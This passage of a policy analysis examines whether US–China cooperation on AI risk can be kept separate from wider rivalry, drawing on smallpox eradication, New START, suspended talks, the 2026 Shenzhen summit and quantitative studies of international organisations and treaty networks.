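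Compartmentalization can be a policy or an outcome. A government follows the policy if it refuses to use cooperation on one issue as leverage on another, or to suspend that cooperation as a punishment. The outcome occurs if cooperation continues at about the level it would have reached without disputes over other issues. A government can adopt the policy without getting the outcome, because the other government can still end or suspend cooperation. For example, the Biden administration called climate change a standalone issue in its dealings with China in 2021, but China suspended the climate talks the following year.

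### The insulation dilemma

Separating AI cooperation from rivalry protects it from disputes, but may also stop the goodwill it creates from spreading to other issues. Suppose American officials become convinced that China will report AI accidents whatever happens over Taiwan. They can then rely on the reports during a crisis, but for the same reason they can learn nothing from them about China's intentions towards Taiwan. Keeping the issues separate also prevents the two governments from using one agreement to enforce another.

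Whether compartmentalization is worthwhile depends on how much goodwill it blocks. Suppose a working incident channel is worth 10 units a year to the two countries, and the goodwill it creates adds *g* units a year to their cooperation on other issues. Suppose also that, without compartmentalization, quarrels over other issues close the channel one year in five. The channel is then worth an average of 0.8 × (10 + *g*) a year. Complete compartmentalization keeps the channel open every year but blocks the goodwill, so the average is 10. Compartmentalization is therefore better unless *g* is more than 2.5, a quarter of the channel's own value.

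This probably understates the case for a wall, since an incident channel is most useful when relations are bad. If it is worth 5 in a calm year and 30 in a year with a quarrel, its average value is still 10. But an unprotected channel works only in the calm years, when it is worth least, and *g* would have to be more than 7.5 to make up for that. Nothing in the record of the AI talks suggests that goodwill from them is worth nearly that much.

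The dilemma is also less strict than it looks, because keeping disputes out of AI talks doesn't require keeping the benefits in. A promise not to suspend the talks over Taiwan protects them from that dispute, but health officials can still borrow a test that AI researchers developed to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The test works equally well whether or not the governments involved trust each other. Compartmentalization therefore mainly limits carry-over that depends on trust or bargaining, and has little effect on carry-over that depends on knowledge.

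Relationships formed in one area of cooperation can also carry over to another. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov worked together on sudden cardiac death in the 1970s, under a health agreement between their governments. Neither government had linked heart disease to nuclear weapons, but in 1980 the two men helped to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Chazov was also one of Leonid Brezhnev's doctors, so he had better access to the Soviet leadership than most disarmament campaigners.

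Even some trust may carry over from AI cooperation to the wider rivalry. A government that keeps sending AI alerts during a military crisis gives some evidence that it doesn't want the crisis to escalate, though this doesn't show that it will compromise on whatever caused the crisis.

### Smallpox and New START

The Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed in 1958 that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Donald Henderson, an American, ran the intensified campaign that began in 1967, and the United States paid for much of the work in West and Central Africa. The campaign continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered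 Afghanistan.

Both countries had their own reasons to take part. They were still vaccinating their populations against a disease that travellers could bring back, and both could stop vaccinating once the virus was gone. Most of the work took place in other countries, under an organisation that belonged to neither superpower, so it gave them little to fight about.

The WHO drew on the experience of the smallpox teams when it began a wider programme of childhood vaccination in 1974. But even on smallpox, Soviet cooperation was only partial. In 1971 the Soviet authorities hid an outbreak in the city of Aralsk that killed three people. Some researchers trace it to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Soviet laboratories continued to develop the virus as a weapon after the WHO had declared smallpox eradicated.

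New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a harder test because it concerned the rivalry itself. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. In early March 2014, after Russian troops had seized Crimea, Russian news agencies quoted an unnamed defence official saying that Moscow might stop the inspections. Moscow did not stop them, and both countries met the treaty's limits by the deadline in February 2018.

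Other nuclear cooperation fared worse. Washington suspended civilian nuclear projects with Russia in 2014, and by the end of that year Moscow had decided to end most joint work on securing nuclear material at Russian sites. Inspections probably held up better because both sides gained from them. Each military could carry out the same number and learn about the other's weapons, so a government that ended them would have lost information too. American help with Russian security seemed to Moscow more like a favour from a country that was punishing it.

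### Four suspensions

Later disputes did more damage.

| Trigger | What stopped | What survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels three sets of military talks and suspends climate talks and cooperation on drugs, crime and the return of illegal migrants | Embassies, trade talks, and an agreement three weeks later on inspecting the audits of Chinese companies |
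| February 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China does not take a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin; the US secretary of state has already postponed a trip to Beijing | The telephone link itself, and a meeting of the two countries' top diplomats in Munich two weeks later |
| February 2023: Western arms for Ukraine, and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases | Russia suspends New START, including its inspections and exchanges of data | The limits on warheads and launchers, which Russia says it will respect, and notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement |
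| July 2024: American arms sales to Taiwan | China halts talks on arms control and non-proliferation | Military contacts, advance notice of a Chinese missile test that September, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in November |

In 2022 China suspended cooperation that Washington wanted but kept the audit agreement, without which American regulators might have forced Chinese companies off the New York stock exchanges. When one side values cooperation more, the other can use it as leverage in a dispute over something else, as it could in a linked deal, even if nobody has formally linked the two issues.

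The unanswered call is the most worrying precedent for AI. The two governments had set up the Defense Telephone Link for crises, and Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. Chinese officials have a reason not to answer, because they have long suspected that crisis channels encourage American patrols near China by making them safer. They could object to an AI incident channel on the same grounds if they came to believe that it made it easier for the United States to race ahead.

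The measures that survived usually required no friendly meeting or served each government's own interests. Russia could keep to the New START limits without letting American inspectors onto its bases. Advance notice of a missile test protects the country that sends it by reducing the chance that someone mistakes the test for an attack. These measures are close to what Keohane called harmony, so they are durable but demand little.

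Russia's change of behaviour between 2014 and 2023 also suggests that cooperation is harder to keep separate from a quarrel when both concern the same thing. In 2014 the quarrel was over Crimea and sanctions, not the nuclear forces under inspection. By 2023 Ukraine had struck airfields that housed some of the bombers covered by the treaty, and Vladimir Putin accused the West of helping with the attacks while it was asking to inspect the same bases.

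The inspections were also vulnerable because they had already stopped. The two countries paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that sanctions made it difficult for its inspectors to travel. Russia therefore never had to expel any inspectors, and the inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired, nearly three years after its suspension. The AI incident channel is in a similar position because it has not opened, so either government could abandon it without having to shut it down.

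Suspensions don't always last. China resumed climate talks in November 2022, after about three months, and agreed to resume high-level military talks a year later. The military contacts took longest to recover, even though they had the most to do with preventing an accidental war.

### The oasis and the desert

In September 2021, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship between their countries. The United States hoped that climate cooperation could be an oasis, Wang said, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too.

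Wang's argument is partly about domestic politics. Officials need their leaders' support to cooperate with a rival, and leaders find it harder to give that support when the public and the army see the rival as an enemy. The argument is also about fairness, because the United States would get China's help where it wanted it and keep up its pressure everywhere else. In June 2021, for example, American customs officers began to block imports containing material from a Chinese company that supplied the solar industry, because of evidence of forced labour. However good the reasons, the United States was asking for climate cooperation while restricting part of a Chinese industry on which that cooperation depends.

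The record supports Wang only in part. China and the United States issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow ten weeks after his remark, although the wider relationship had hardly improved. China suspended the climate talks nine months later, which fits "sooner or later". But a desert spreads without anyone deciding that it should. China's government chose to suspend the talks and later to resume them, so Wang's remark was as much a statement of policy as a prediction.

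The complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. The separation between risk cooperation and rivalry lasts only if both sides prefer it to the alternative. A government that thinks the other side drew the boundary to suit itself will be tempted to ignore it.

### An AI dialogue without bargains

In July 2026, Brookings published the fullest recent proposal for compartmentalizing AI, by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander. They want technical experts from the American and Chinese governments to meet regularly and share how they test models and reduce risks. The experts would discuss only cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open-source models.

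The two governments would adopt safety measures in parallel, each for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a possible model. On their reading, Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce that humans would control nuclear weapons, but neither made his country's policy conditional on the other's. Red lines or limits on releasing models might come later, once the exchanges had restored a minimum of trust.

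This design avoids some of the ways that talks fail. It includes no bargain that one side could accuse the other of breaking, and a government that adopts a better test because it works has no reason to drop it after a quarrel. But the meetings would be as easy to suspend as the climate talks were in 2022, which also consisted largely of exchanges between officials. Governments would keep what they had learned after a suspension, though the urgent calls that MacCarthy and Schonander hope for might no longer happen.

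Relying on parallel action also limits what the dialogue could achieve, because it works only for precautions that a country would want even if its rival took none. A government might accept a more burdensome step, such as delaying a powerful model, only if the other did the same. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks that lead to some constraints on both countries' AI, mostly on China's. The proposal rejects that aim as too close to arms control. Its more modest aim is more realistic for the next year or two, given what Washington and Beijing have managed so far.

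American writers with different views on China agree that export controls should stay out of AI safety talks. McGuire holds this view even though he favours much tighter controls, and Kimmel would leave them to the economic talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, opposes any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and notes that Washington rejected the idea in 2024. According to Singer, the Chinese delegation in Geneva that year wanted the controls lifted. Keeping them out of the talks would therefore exclude China's main grievance, which is the kind of arrangement Wang complained about. It may still be right for Washington, but Beijing will need another reason to respect it.

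### A pillar of the relationship or a way to manage risk

Beijing and Washington may want the AI dialogue for different purposes. Geopolitechs argues that China sees it as a pillar of the whole relationship, much as it saw the climate talks, while the United States sees it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Its evidence is mainly the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva in 2024, when the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side and the science and technology agencies only supported it.

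If this is right, the two governments will disagree about what a suspension means. Beijing would see cancelling a meeting that symbolises good relations as a natural way to protest when relations are bad, while Washington would see it as needlessly giving up a safeguard over an unrelated dispute.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting fits this reading. Xinhua reported Xi's call for coordination on AI safety in a list that ran from trade to Taiwan. The item just before AI was cooperation on drugs, the return of illegal migrants, and fraud, which Xi said had produced good results. China had suspended cooperation on drugs and migrants in August 2022, during a crisis over Taiwan. Both recovered, but their place next to AI on the list suggests that China might also suspend the AI dialogue after another such crisis.

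Still, the contrast is probably too simple now. Xi has pressed for AI safeguards in meetings where Trump resisted them, including at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China therefore seems to care about the risks as well as the symbolism. The United States also no longer runs the dialogue as a specialised channel. Xinhua reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, led the AI discussions in New York that month, where they were meeting to discuss trade.

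That arrangement makes it harder to keep AI separate from trade, since the same three people can exchange a concession on tariffs for one on AI. But it might also protect the AI dialogue, because China did not cut off the trade talks in 2022 and both governments now need them to maintain their tariff truce. An AI item on the trade agenda will probably last as long as the trade talks do, and could end with them.

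### Chip controls and the Shenzhen meeting

The November 2026 summit was a small test of compartmentalization. On Monday 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. Data centres abroad that serve customers from China must identify who is using their computers, and sales of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule took effect immediately.

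Beijing protested the next day. Guo Jiakun, who had announced the AI dialogue in May, called the rule economic coercion and said it went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but neither statement included a threat to the AI dialogue.

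Trump and Xi met on 19 November as planned and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect this understanding, which had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. Compartmentalization was therefore a policy, at least on the American side, and that day the two leaders did keep cooperation on risk apart from their rivalry.

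But there were other reasons for the meeting to go ahead. Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and would have spoiled it by snubbing his most important guest. The tariff truce was due to run out on 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes how the two presidents also made a show of their friendship. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. And the understanding, which the Chinese readout doesn't mention, had no visible downside for China.

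The episode is weak evidence that China was deliberately keeping AI safety separate from the chip dispute. Suppose the meeting and the understanding had roughly a 95% chance of going ahead if it was, and an 80% chance if it was not, because Xi wanted the summit anyway. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of deliberate separation at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. A cancellation would have been much more informative, lowering the figure to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

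The separation also seems incomplete on the American side. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, Tang reported. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, but if he was right, the wish for calm relations delayed a chip control even while American officials said that diplomacy and export controls were separate. The delay would not be carry-over from the AI dialogue in particular, since Trump was talking about the relationship as a whole.

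A better test would involve something Beijing could harm Washington by withholding, and a dispute that matters more to Chinese leaders than rented chips. If the incident channel were working and China answered an alert the week after a large American arms sale to Taiwan, that would greatly strengthen the case that the two countries can keep risk cooperation separate from their rivalry over the long term.

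## Do shared institutions reduce conflict between states?

The United States and China have had only a handful of crises since 2022, too few to show statistically whether cooperation on one issue restrains them on another. Political scientists have therefore studied thousands of pairs of states to see whether two states that belong to more of the same international organisations are less likely to threaten or fight each other. Many of these organisations deal with trade, transport, health or other civilian matters. If joint membership in them makes military conflict less likely, then cooperation on civilian matters carries over to security on a large scale.

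The idea that shared institutions reduce conflict goes back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795 that lasting peace would rest on representative government, trade and a law among states. That law now includes international organisations, which researchers usually define as permanent bodies set up by agreement between governments, with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings. There were 37 such bodies in 1909 and 293 in 1990.

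In 1970, J. David Singer and Michael Wallace made one of the first systematic tests. They found that governments create many organisations just after wars, but found little evidence that these organisations made later wars less likely.

### How an organisation might prevent a fight

Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, revived the question and described several ways organisations might reduce conflict. A few can punish an aggressor, as the UN Security Council can in principle. Others mediate. In 1967, for instance, NATO's secretary-general, Manlio Brosio, helped to mediate between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. Nearly all pass on information, which helps governments notice cheating and avoid misjudging what others want. Officials who have to justify themselves in the same forum year after year may come to accept common norms. Organisations that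 promote trade also make conflict more damaging to their members, because each comes to depend on the others' prosperity.

Of these mechanisms, an AI dialogue could most easily use information exchange, because two governments can do this without anyone's help. Mediation needs a third party, and trade takes years to build up.

Russett and colleagues counted the organisations two states had in common and gave each the same weight, so the commission for navigation on the Rhine counted as much as NATO. They did not test the mechanisms separately.

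### One pair of states in one year

In the usual design, each case is one pair of states in one year, so France and Italy in 1960 and in 1961 count as two cases. Researchers record whether the pair had a militarised dispute that year, meaning that one government deliberately threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They then estimate how the chance of a dispute varies with the number of shared organisations, holding constant other things that affect it, such as distance, alliances and relative power.

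Russett and colleagues applied this design to the years from 1950 to 1985. They included only pairs of neighbours and pairs that included a major power, since most other pairs had little opportunity to fight. This left 19,752 cases. On average, both states in a pair were members of 33 of the same organisations, although the United States and the People's Republic of China shared none before 1971.

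For a typical pair of neighbours, the chance of a dispute in any year was 9.3%. It was 7.2%, or 23% lower, when the pair had one standard deviation more shared memberships, and 35% lower when both states were fully democratic.

The estimates imply that a standard deviation is about 17 organisations. One more shared organisation would lower the chance of a dispute only from 9.3% to about 9.2%. So even if shared membership causes peace, one new forum should make very little difference on average.

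### The simple count does not hold up

Later researchers got conflicting results from similar data. Two states that fought last year are more likely to fight this year, so researchers began to adjust for how long each pair had been at peace. *Power Positions* (Hafner-Burton and Montgomery, 2006) reports that two studies that did so found more disputes between states with more organisations in common. But when Russett and colleagues made a similar adjustment in 1998, the peaceful effect of shared membership became stronger.

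Hafner-Burton and Montgomery analysed 149,403 cases from 1885 to 1992, including pairs of distant states. In their main results, shared membership was associated with more disputes. When they counted only the first year of each dispute, it was associated with fewer. The direction of the result depends on whether a two-year dispute counts once or twice, so it is a poor basis for predicting what a new institution will do.

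One reason for the confusion may be that countries active in world affairs join many organisations and also have more interests to quarrel about. In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004) allowed for this by including the number of diplomatic missions that states sent or received. They found no significant link between shared membership and peace when they treated all organisations alike. When they distinguished between types, security organisations with strong institutions had the most effect. An organisation that can investigate a dispute or intervene in it can do more than one that only holds an annual conference.

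Bruce Russett also became more cautious about the simple count. In *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, Pevehouse and Russett (2006) acknowledged that the evidence on organisations was weaker than that on democracy and trade. They proposed that it is mainly democratic organisations, those whose members are largely democracies, that promote peace, because such organisations are better at making commitments credible, settling disputes and socialising their members. This is plausible, but democracies rarely fight one another anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of the organisation from the effect of its members being democracies.

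### Position in the network

Other researchers think it is a mistake to look at only two states at a time. When two members of a thirty-member organisation quarrel, any of the other 28 might step in. Dorussen and Ward (2008), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Kantian Peace*, accept that most organisations are weak, but argue that organisations matter mainly because the ties among their members give third countries more ways to pass messages and intervene. Lupu and Greenhill (2017), in *The networked peace*, likewise consider it too narrow to count the organisations that two states share, and look at clusters of states that share many.

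Hafner-Burton and Montgomery took some of their ideas from research on schoolchildren, whose aggression depends partly on group membership and popularity. They measured a state's prestige by adding up its shared memberships with every other state. On average, a pair of states had a 0.24% chance of a dispute each year. The chance was 0.29% for two states with equal prestige but 0.06% for the pair with the widest gap, perhaps because a clear ranking discourages challenges. States that belonged to large groups with similar memberships fought more often.

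On this view, organisations can encourage conflict as well as restrain it. The result isn't reassuring about the United States and China, since both belong to most major organisations and they probably have similar prestige.

In *IGO membership, network convergence, and credible signaling in militarized disputes*, Kinne (2013) looked at changes over time. Two states converge when they come to work with the same third countries through the organisations they join. Kinne treats convergence as a costly signal, in Kydd's sense, because a state has to negotiate its way into these organisations, accept their rules and perhaps disappoint its old partners.

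In data from 1970 to 2000, a one-standard-deviation increase in convergence over eight to ten years reduced the chance that one state would start a dispute with the other by nearly 30%. A higher number of shared organisations was again associated with more conflict.

Georgia shows how the two measures can differ. Between 1995 and 2005, the number of organisations it shared with Russia rose from 32 to 36, which suggests closer cooperation. But Georgia was joining bodies dominated by Western countries and had left a Russian-led security pact, so by Kinne's measure of convergence, the similarity between the two countries' memberships fell by 47%. Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, so convergence was the better warning sign. However, Georgia had turned to the West partly because it feared Russia, so the change in its memberships may have been more a result of the dispute than a cause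 of it.

Kinne also found that convergence through economic organisations with formal rules but no strong enforcement powers reduced the chance of a dispute by more than 20%. Convergence through military organisations had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the importance Boehmer and colleagues give to security bodies. Kinne suggests that military organisations admit only states their members already trust, so joining one reveals little new.

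This finding matters most for carry-over because it connects economic cooperation with military restraint. If economic organisations caused the restraint, that would be strong evidence that cooperation spreads.

### Do organisations bring peace, or do peaceful states join them?

Friendly states are more likely to join organisations together, so shared membership could be correlated with peace even if it did nothing to cause it. Suppose 1,000 friendly pairs of states each have a dispute in 2% of years, and 1,000 hostile pairs each have one in 10% of years. Suppose also that shared membership has no effect on either rate, and that 80% of the friendly pairs but only 20% of the hostile pairs share many memberships.

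| Shared memberships | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Expected disputes a year | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many | 800 | 200 | 16 + 20 = 36 | 3.6% |
| Few | 200 | 800 | 4 + 80 = 84 | 8.4% |

Pairs of states that share many memberships in international organisations have 57% fewer disputes, although the organisations have done nothing to prevent them. Researchers could solve this selection problem by comparing friendly pairs only with each other, but they can't observe friendliness directly, so they rely on signs of it, such as alliances and trade.

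US–China relations illustrate the difficulty. The two countries shared no organisations before 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's seat at the UN, and their relations improved greatly in the 1970s. But Kissinger secretly visited Beijing in July 1971, three months before the UN vote, because both governments wanted help against the Soviet Union. A comparison of the 1960s with the 1970s would show more shared memberships and less hostility, even though the improvement was mostly due to a common enemy.

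Selection can also work the other way, because governments sometimes set up an institution when they fear a conflict. Such an institution might do a lot of good and still appear in the data alongside frequent disputes. The US–China incident channel is probably an example, since two governments that trusted each other's explanations would need it less.

#### How well the studies deal with selection

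Russett and colleagues compared each year's disputes with the previous year's memberships, so that a dispute could not affect the membership figure used to explain it. This does little to rule out the possibility that a friendship begun ten years earlier led to both the memberships and the peace. They also ran the analysis in reverse and found that pairs of states that had just had a dispute shared about two fewer organisations the following year. They interpreted this as a virtuous circle, in which peace and shared organisations reinforce each other.

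To separate the two directions, they tried three methods of estimating both at once. They left the question for later work because the methods gave conflicting results, even on whether some effects were positive or negative. Their 23% is therefore best read as a description of which states had fewer disputes, not as a forecast of what would happen if two hostile states joined more organisations.

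In one test, Kinne compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, which removes permanent differences such as distance, and the effect of convergence remained. It also remained when he accounted for how similarly the two states voted at the UN and chose their allies, and for recent changes in these similarities.

That handles the problem better than the other studies here do, but it can't rule out that some other change affected both memberships and conflict. At the end of the Cold War, for example, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria joined Western organisations, and their governments also stopped regarding the West as an enemy. UN votes and alliances only partly measure such a change.

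Kinne also argues that selection is a weaker objection than it seems, because in his theory peaceful states reveal their intentions by choosing costly memberships. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it limits how the finding can be used. If memberships work by revealing which states are peaceful, persuading a hostile state to join would not make it peaceful.

Another statistical problem is that disputes are not independent of one another. The data record Iraq's 1991 conflict with a large coalition as a separate dispute with each member, although all arose from the invasion of Kuwait. Ward, Siverson and Cao (2007), in *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, allowed for such connections and for geography. Shared organisations and trade then lost most of their statistical power, while democracy still went with fewer disputes. Kinne later used two methods designed for connected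 disputes, and the effect of convergence survived both. The older result about the number of shared organisations is therefore in more doubt than the newer one about common partners.

Organisations may also affect how long a dispute lasts. In *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010) found that disputes from 1950 to 2000 were shorter when the two sides shared more memberships. They corrected for the fact that only some pairs of states get into disputes at all. This is useful, but it doesn't account for which states join organisations, so part of the result could still arise because friendly states tend to join the same ones.

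Together, the studies make it fairly likely that states that come to share the same partners have fewer disputes. The evidence that organisations cause the difference is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence that the sheer number of organisations matters.

### What applies to a dialogue between two governments

The US–China AI dialogue would not appear in these data. Russett and colleagues left out purely bilateral bodies, and the dialogue also has no secretariat. It has no outside members who could mediate, and no binding rules that would require members to give something up by joining. The findings about strong security organisations and organisations of democracies clearly don't apply to it.

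Kinne's result does not apply to the dialogue between the United States and China either, because taking part in it does not lead China to work with America's other partners or give those partners a chance to judge how China behaves. The Geneva channel also lasted less than a year, while the effect of convergence becomes clear only after about five years and is strongest after eight to ten, which is longer than most democratic leaders stay in office.

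Supplying information is the one mechanism the dialogue shares with larger organisations, and the evidence for it is not encouraging. Shannon and colleagues found that organisations designed to help states keep their commitments shortened disputes, while those able only to supply information did not. Kinne likewise stresses that information has to be credible before it can change how governments bargain. An incident channel would supply information but would not hold either side to its commitments.

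An incident channel might achieve more, though. In an ordinary military dispute, each government gains by exaggerating how far it is willing to go, so the other discounts what it says. After a genuine AI accident, the government responsible would want the other to know the truth but would have difficulty proving it. Technical evidence might help. The statistical studies can't settle whether such evidence would help, because an accident counts as a militarised dispute only if one of the governments deliberately responds with a threat or with force.

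A dialogue with more members would be more like the organisations in the studies. For example, if China joined the international network of AI testing institutes and the network adopted formal rules for comparing results, Chinese officials would work regularly with several of America's partners. The network would then resemble the rule-based economic bodies for which Kinne found the largest effect, though it would still be one organisation among dozens.

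In January 2026, however, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of international organisations and UN bodies. If the 1998 estimate did describe cause and effect, leaving ten organisations that China also belongs to would raise the risk of conflict between the two countries by about ten times as much as one new shared AI organisation could lower it.

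## Measuring carry-over from one issue to another

Shared organisations can look more useful than they are when their members are already friendly. Following a single pair of states over time avoids that problem, but relations between any two states improve and worsen, and a good period can produce agreements on several issues at once.

Suppose two rivals go through ten years of thaw and ten years of tension. They reach AI deals in eight of the thaw years and two of the tense ones. They reach nuclear deals in 50% of thaw years and 10% of tense years, whether or not they also reach an AI deal that year.

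| | Thaw years | Tense years | Expected nuclear deals | Share of years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI deal | 8 | 2 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 42% |
| No AI deal | 2 | 8 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 18% |

Nuclear deals are more than twice as common in years with AI deals, although AI deals have no effect on them. The thaw in relations makes both kinds of deal more likely. Among thaw years, 50% have a nuclear deal whether or not there is an AI deal, so the apparent carry-over disappears.

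This remedy requires a measure of the thaw that does not depend on the deals. If historians call 1987 a thaw because of the INF Treaty, they can't then use the thaw to explain the treaty. The remedy can also hide a real effect. If AI deals had turned some tense years into thaw years, nuclear deals would still occur in 50% of thaw years with or without an AI deal. A researcher who looked only at thaw years would conclude that AI talks do nothing, even though they had worked by improving the whole relationship. It is therefore better to measure relations just before each AI deal and compare years that started out alike.

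### What each kind of data can pick up

Event data come from news reports. Researchers, or nowadays software, record who did what to whom and score each act for conflict or cooperation. On a widely used scale that Joshua Goldstein published in 1992, a military attack scores −10 and an extension of military aid +8.3. Event data can show within days whether relations have changed, and in what order things happened. They miss whatever governments keep out of the press, and a total can hide what is happening on each issue. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, for example, the new chip rule and China's protests would have lowered the US–China score, while the presidents' meeting would have raised it. We could learn almost nothing about AI safety from the sum, so researchers have to sort events by issue before adding them up.

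Counts of treaties pick up more lasting commitments, but the records are incomplete. Kinne (2013), in *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, used 1,709 agreements between pairs of states on commodities, military matters, science and fisheries. The data stop at 1980 because some governments take years or decades to publish their agreements. Treaty counts also leave out anything less formal than a treaty. The US-China record on AI consists of a dialogue, some statements and a channel that has not visibly opened, so it would probably count as zero.

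Votes in the UN General Assembly are available for almost every state and year since 1946, which makes them a convenient measure of how much two governments agree about the world in general. They are less useful for detecting an improvement in relations between two governments, because the Assembly rarely votes on the business that two members have with each other. Relations between Washington and Beijing could improve and then get worse again without either government changing how it votes.

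Network models try to account for how agreements depend on other agreements. In the mid-2000s, for instance, the United States signed agreements on military intelligence and logistics with both Japan and South Korea. People in Seoul then began to describe the lack of similar agreements with Japan as a missing link, and the Japanese and South Korean defence ministers discussed them in January 2011, though the two countries did not sign the intelligence agreement until 2016. A study of only Japan and South Korea would miss the American role.

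Kinne's model starts with the agreements in force in one year and simulates how that network changes. States propose agreements one at a time. Each favours the partner that scores best on a weighted list of features, such as trade, distance and the number of partners the two already share, and the other state must also gain from the agreement. The computer adjusts the weights until the simulated networks resemble the real one. The estimated weight on shared partners was 0.5493. Since *e* to the power of 0.5493 is about 1.73, one more shared partner made an agreement about 73% more likely, other things being equal.

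When Kinne looked at the four subjects separately, the figure ranged from about 75% for commodities to nearly 300% for fisheries, so shared partners seem to matter on very different issues. But Kinne did not test whether a fisheries agreement between two states makes a military agreement between them more likely, so the finding does not show carry-over from one issue to another.

### Defence, investment and loans

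Researchers can test for carry-over by simulating two networks together and letting agreements in each affect the other. *Bilateral treaty networks* (Kinne and Peinhardt, 2024) did this for investment treaties and defence cooperation agreements from 1990 to 2010. An investment treaty lets a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration. A defence cooperation agreement covers routine military activities such as joint exercises, training, arms purchases and the exchange of secrets, but does not commit the countries to fight for each other. *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network* (Kinne, 2018) described these agreements as the most common form of institutionalised defence cooperation, with nearly a thousand in force at the time.

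An investment treaty between two states made a defence agreement between them about 95% more likely, but a defence agreement made an investment treaty about 21% less likely. By contrast, older research on trade and alliances had mostly found that alliances increase trade but trade does not lead to alliances.

Kinne and Peinhardt attribute the difference to what governments want from each kind of treaty. Rich countries that export capital look for investment partners who will accept their terms, and a country with many military partners is harder to pressure. Other states were about 75% less likely to choose a country with 38 defence agreements (roughly Argentina's number) for an investment treaty than one with eight (roughly Ecuador's). For defence agreements, governments look for like-minded partners, and having investment treaties with the same third countries suggests that two governments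 are like-minded.

The explanation is plausible but partly hindsight. Kinne and Peinhardt had expected a defence agreement to make an investment treaty between the same two states more likely, and they explained the opposite result after finding it. The 95% is also a relative increase. If a similar pair without an investment treaty had a 1% chance of signing a defence agreement in a given year, the treaty would raise that chance to about 2%.

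A common cause could also explain some of this. The model controls for trade, distance, UN voting and the rest of the network, but an improvement in relations that none of these captured would make both kinds of agreement more likely. UN voting is a particularly doubtful proxy for such an improvement, because states that voted differently were less likely to sign defence agreements, as expected, but more likely to sign investment treaties.

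The 2017 draft of Kinne and Bunte's *Guns or Money?* applied the same method to defence agreements and loans between governments from 1995 to 2010. It found that a loan made a defence agreement about 38% more likely, and a defence agreement made a loan about 42% more likely. The published version concludes that economic and defence cooperation often reinforce each other but sometimes conflict.

In Kyrgyzstan's dealings with Russia, it is fairly clear how the carry-over works, and it has little to do with trust. In January 2009 Russia offered Kyrgyzstan $2 billion in loans and $150 million in aid. The next month the Kyrgyz parliament voted to close an American airbase, while a Russian base about 50 kilometres away stayed open. In late 2012 Moscow agreed to cancel $500 million of Kyrgyz debt, and Kyrgyzstan renewed the Russian lease for 15 years. Russia was probably buying military access,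 which is issue linkage. A network model would record the loan and the base, but its data would look the same if the two governments had grown to trust each other more.

These results suggest that carry-over can be strong in one direction and weak or negative in the other, so a study of AI and nuclear weapons should test both directions. The results are a poor guide to how large carry-over would be between the United States and China, because most governments that sign such agreements are not preparing to fight each other, and the two countries never finished the investment treaty they began negotiating in 2008.

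### Rivers, nature reserves and rivals

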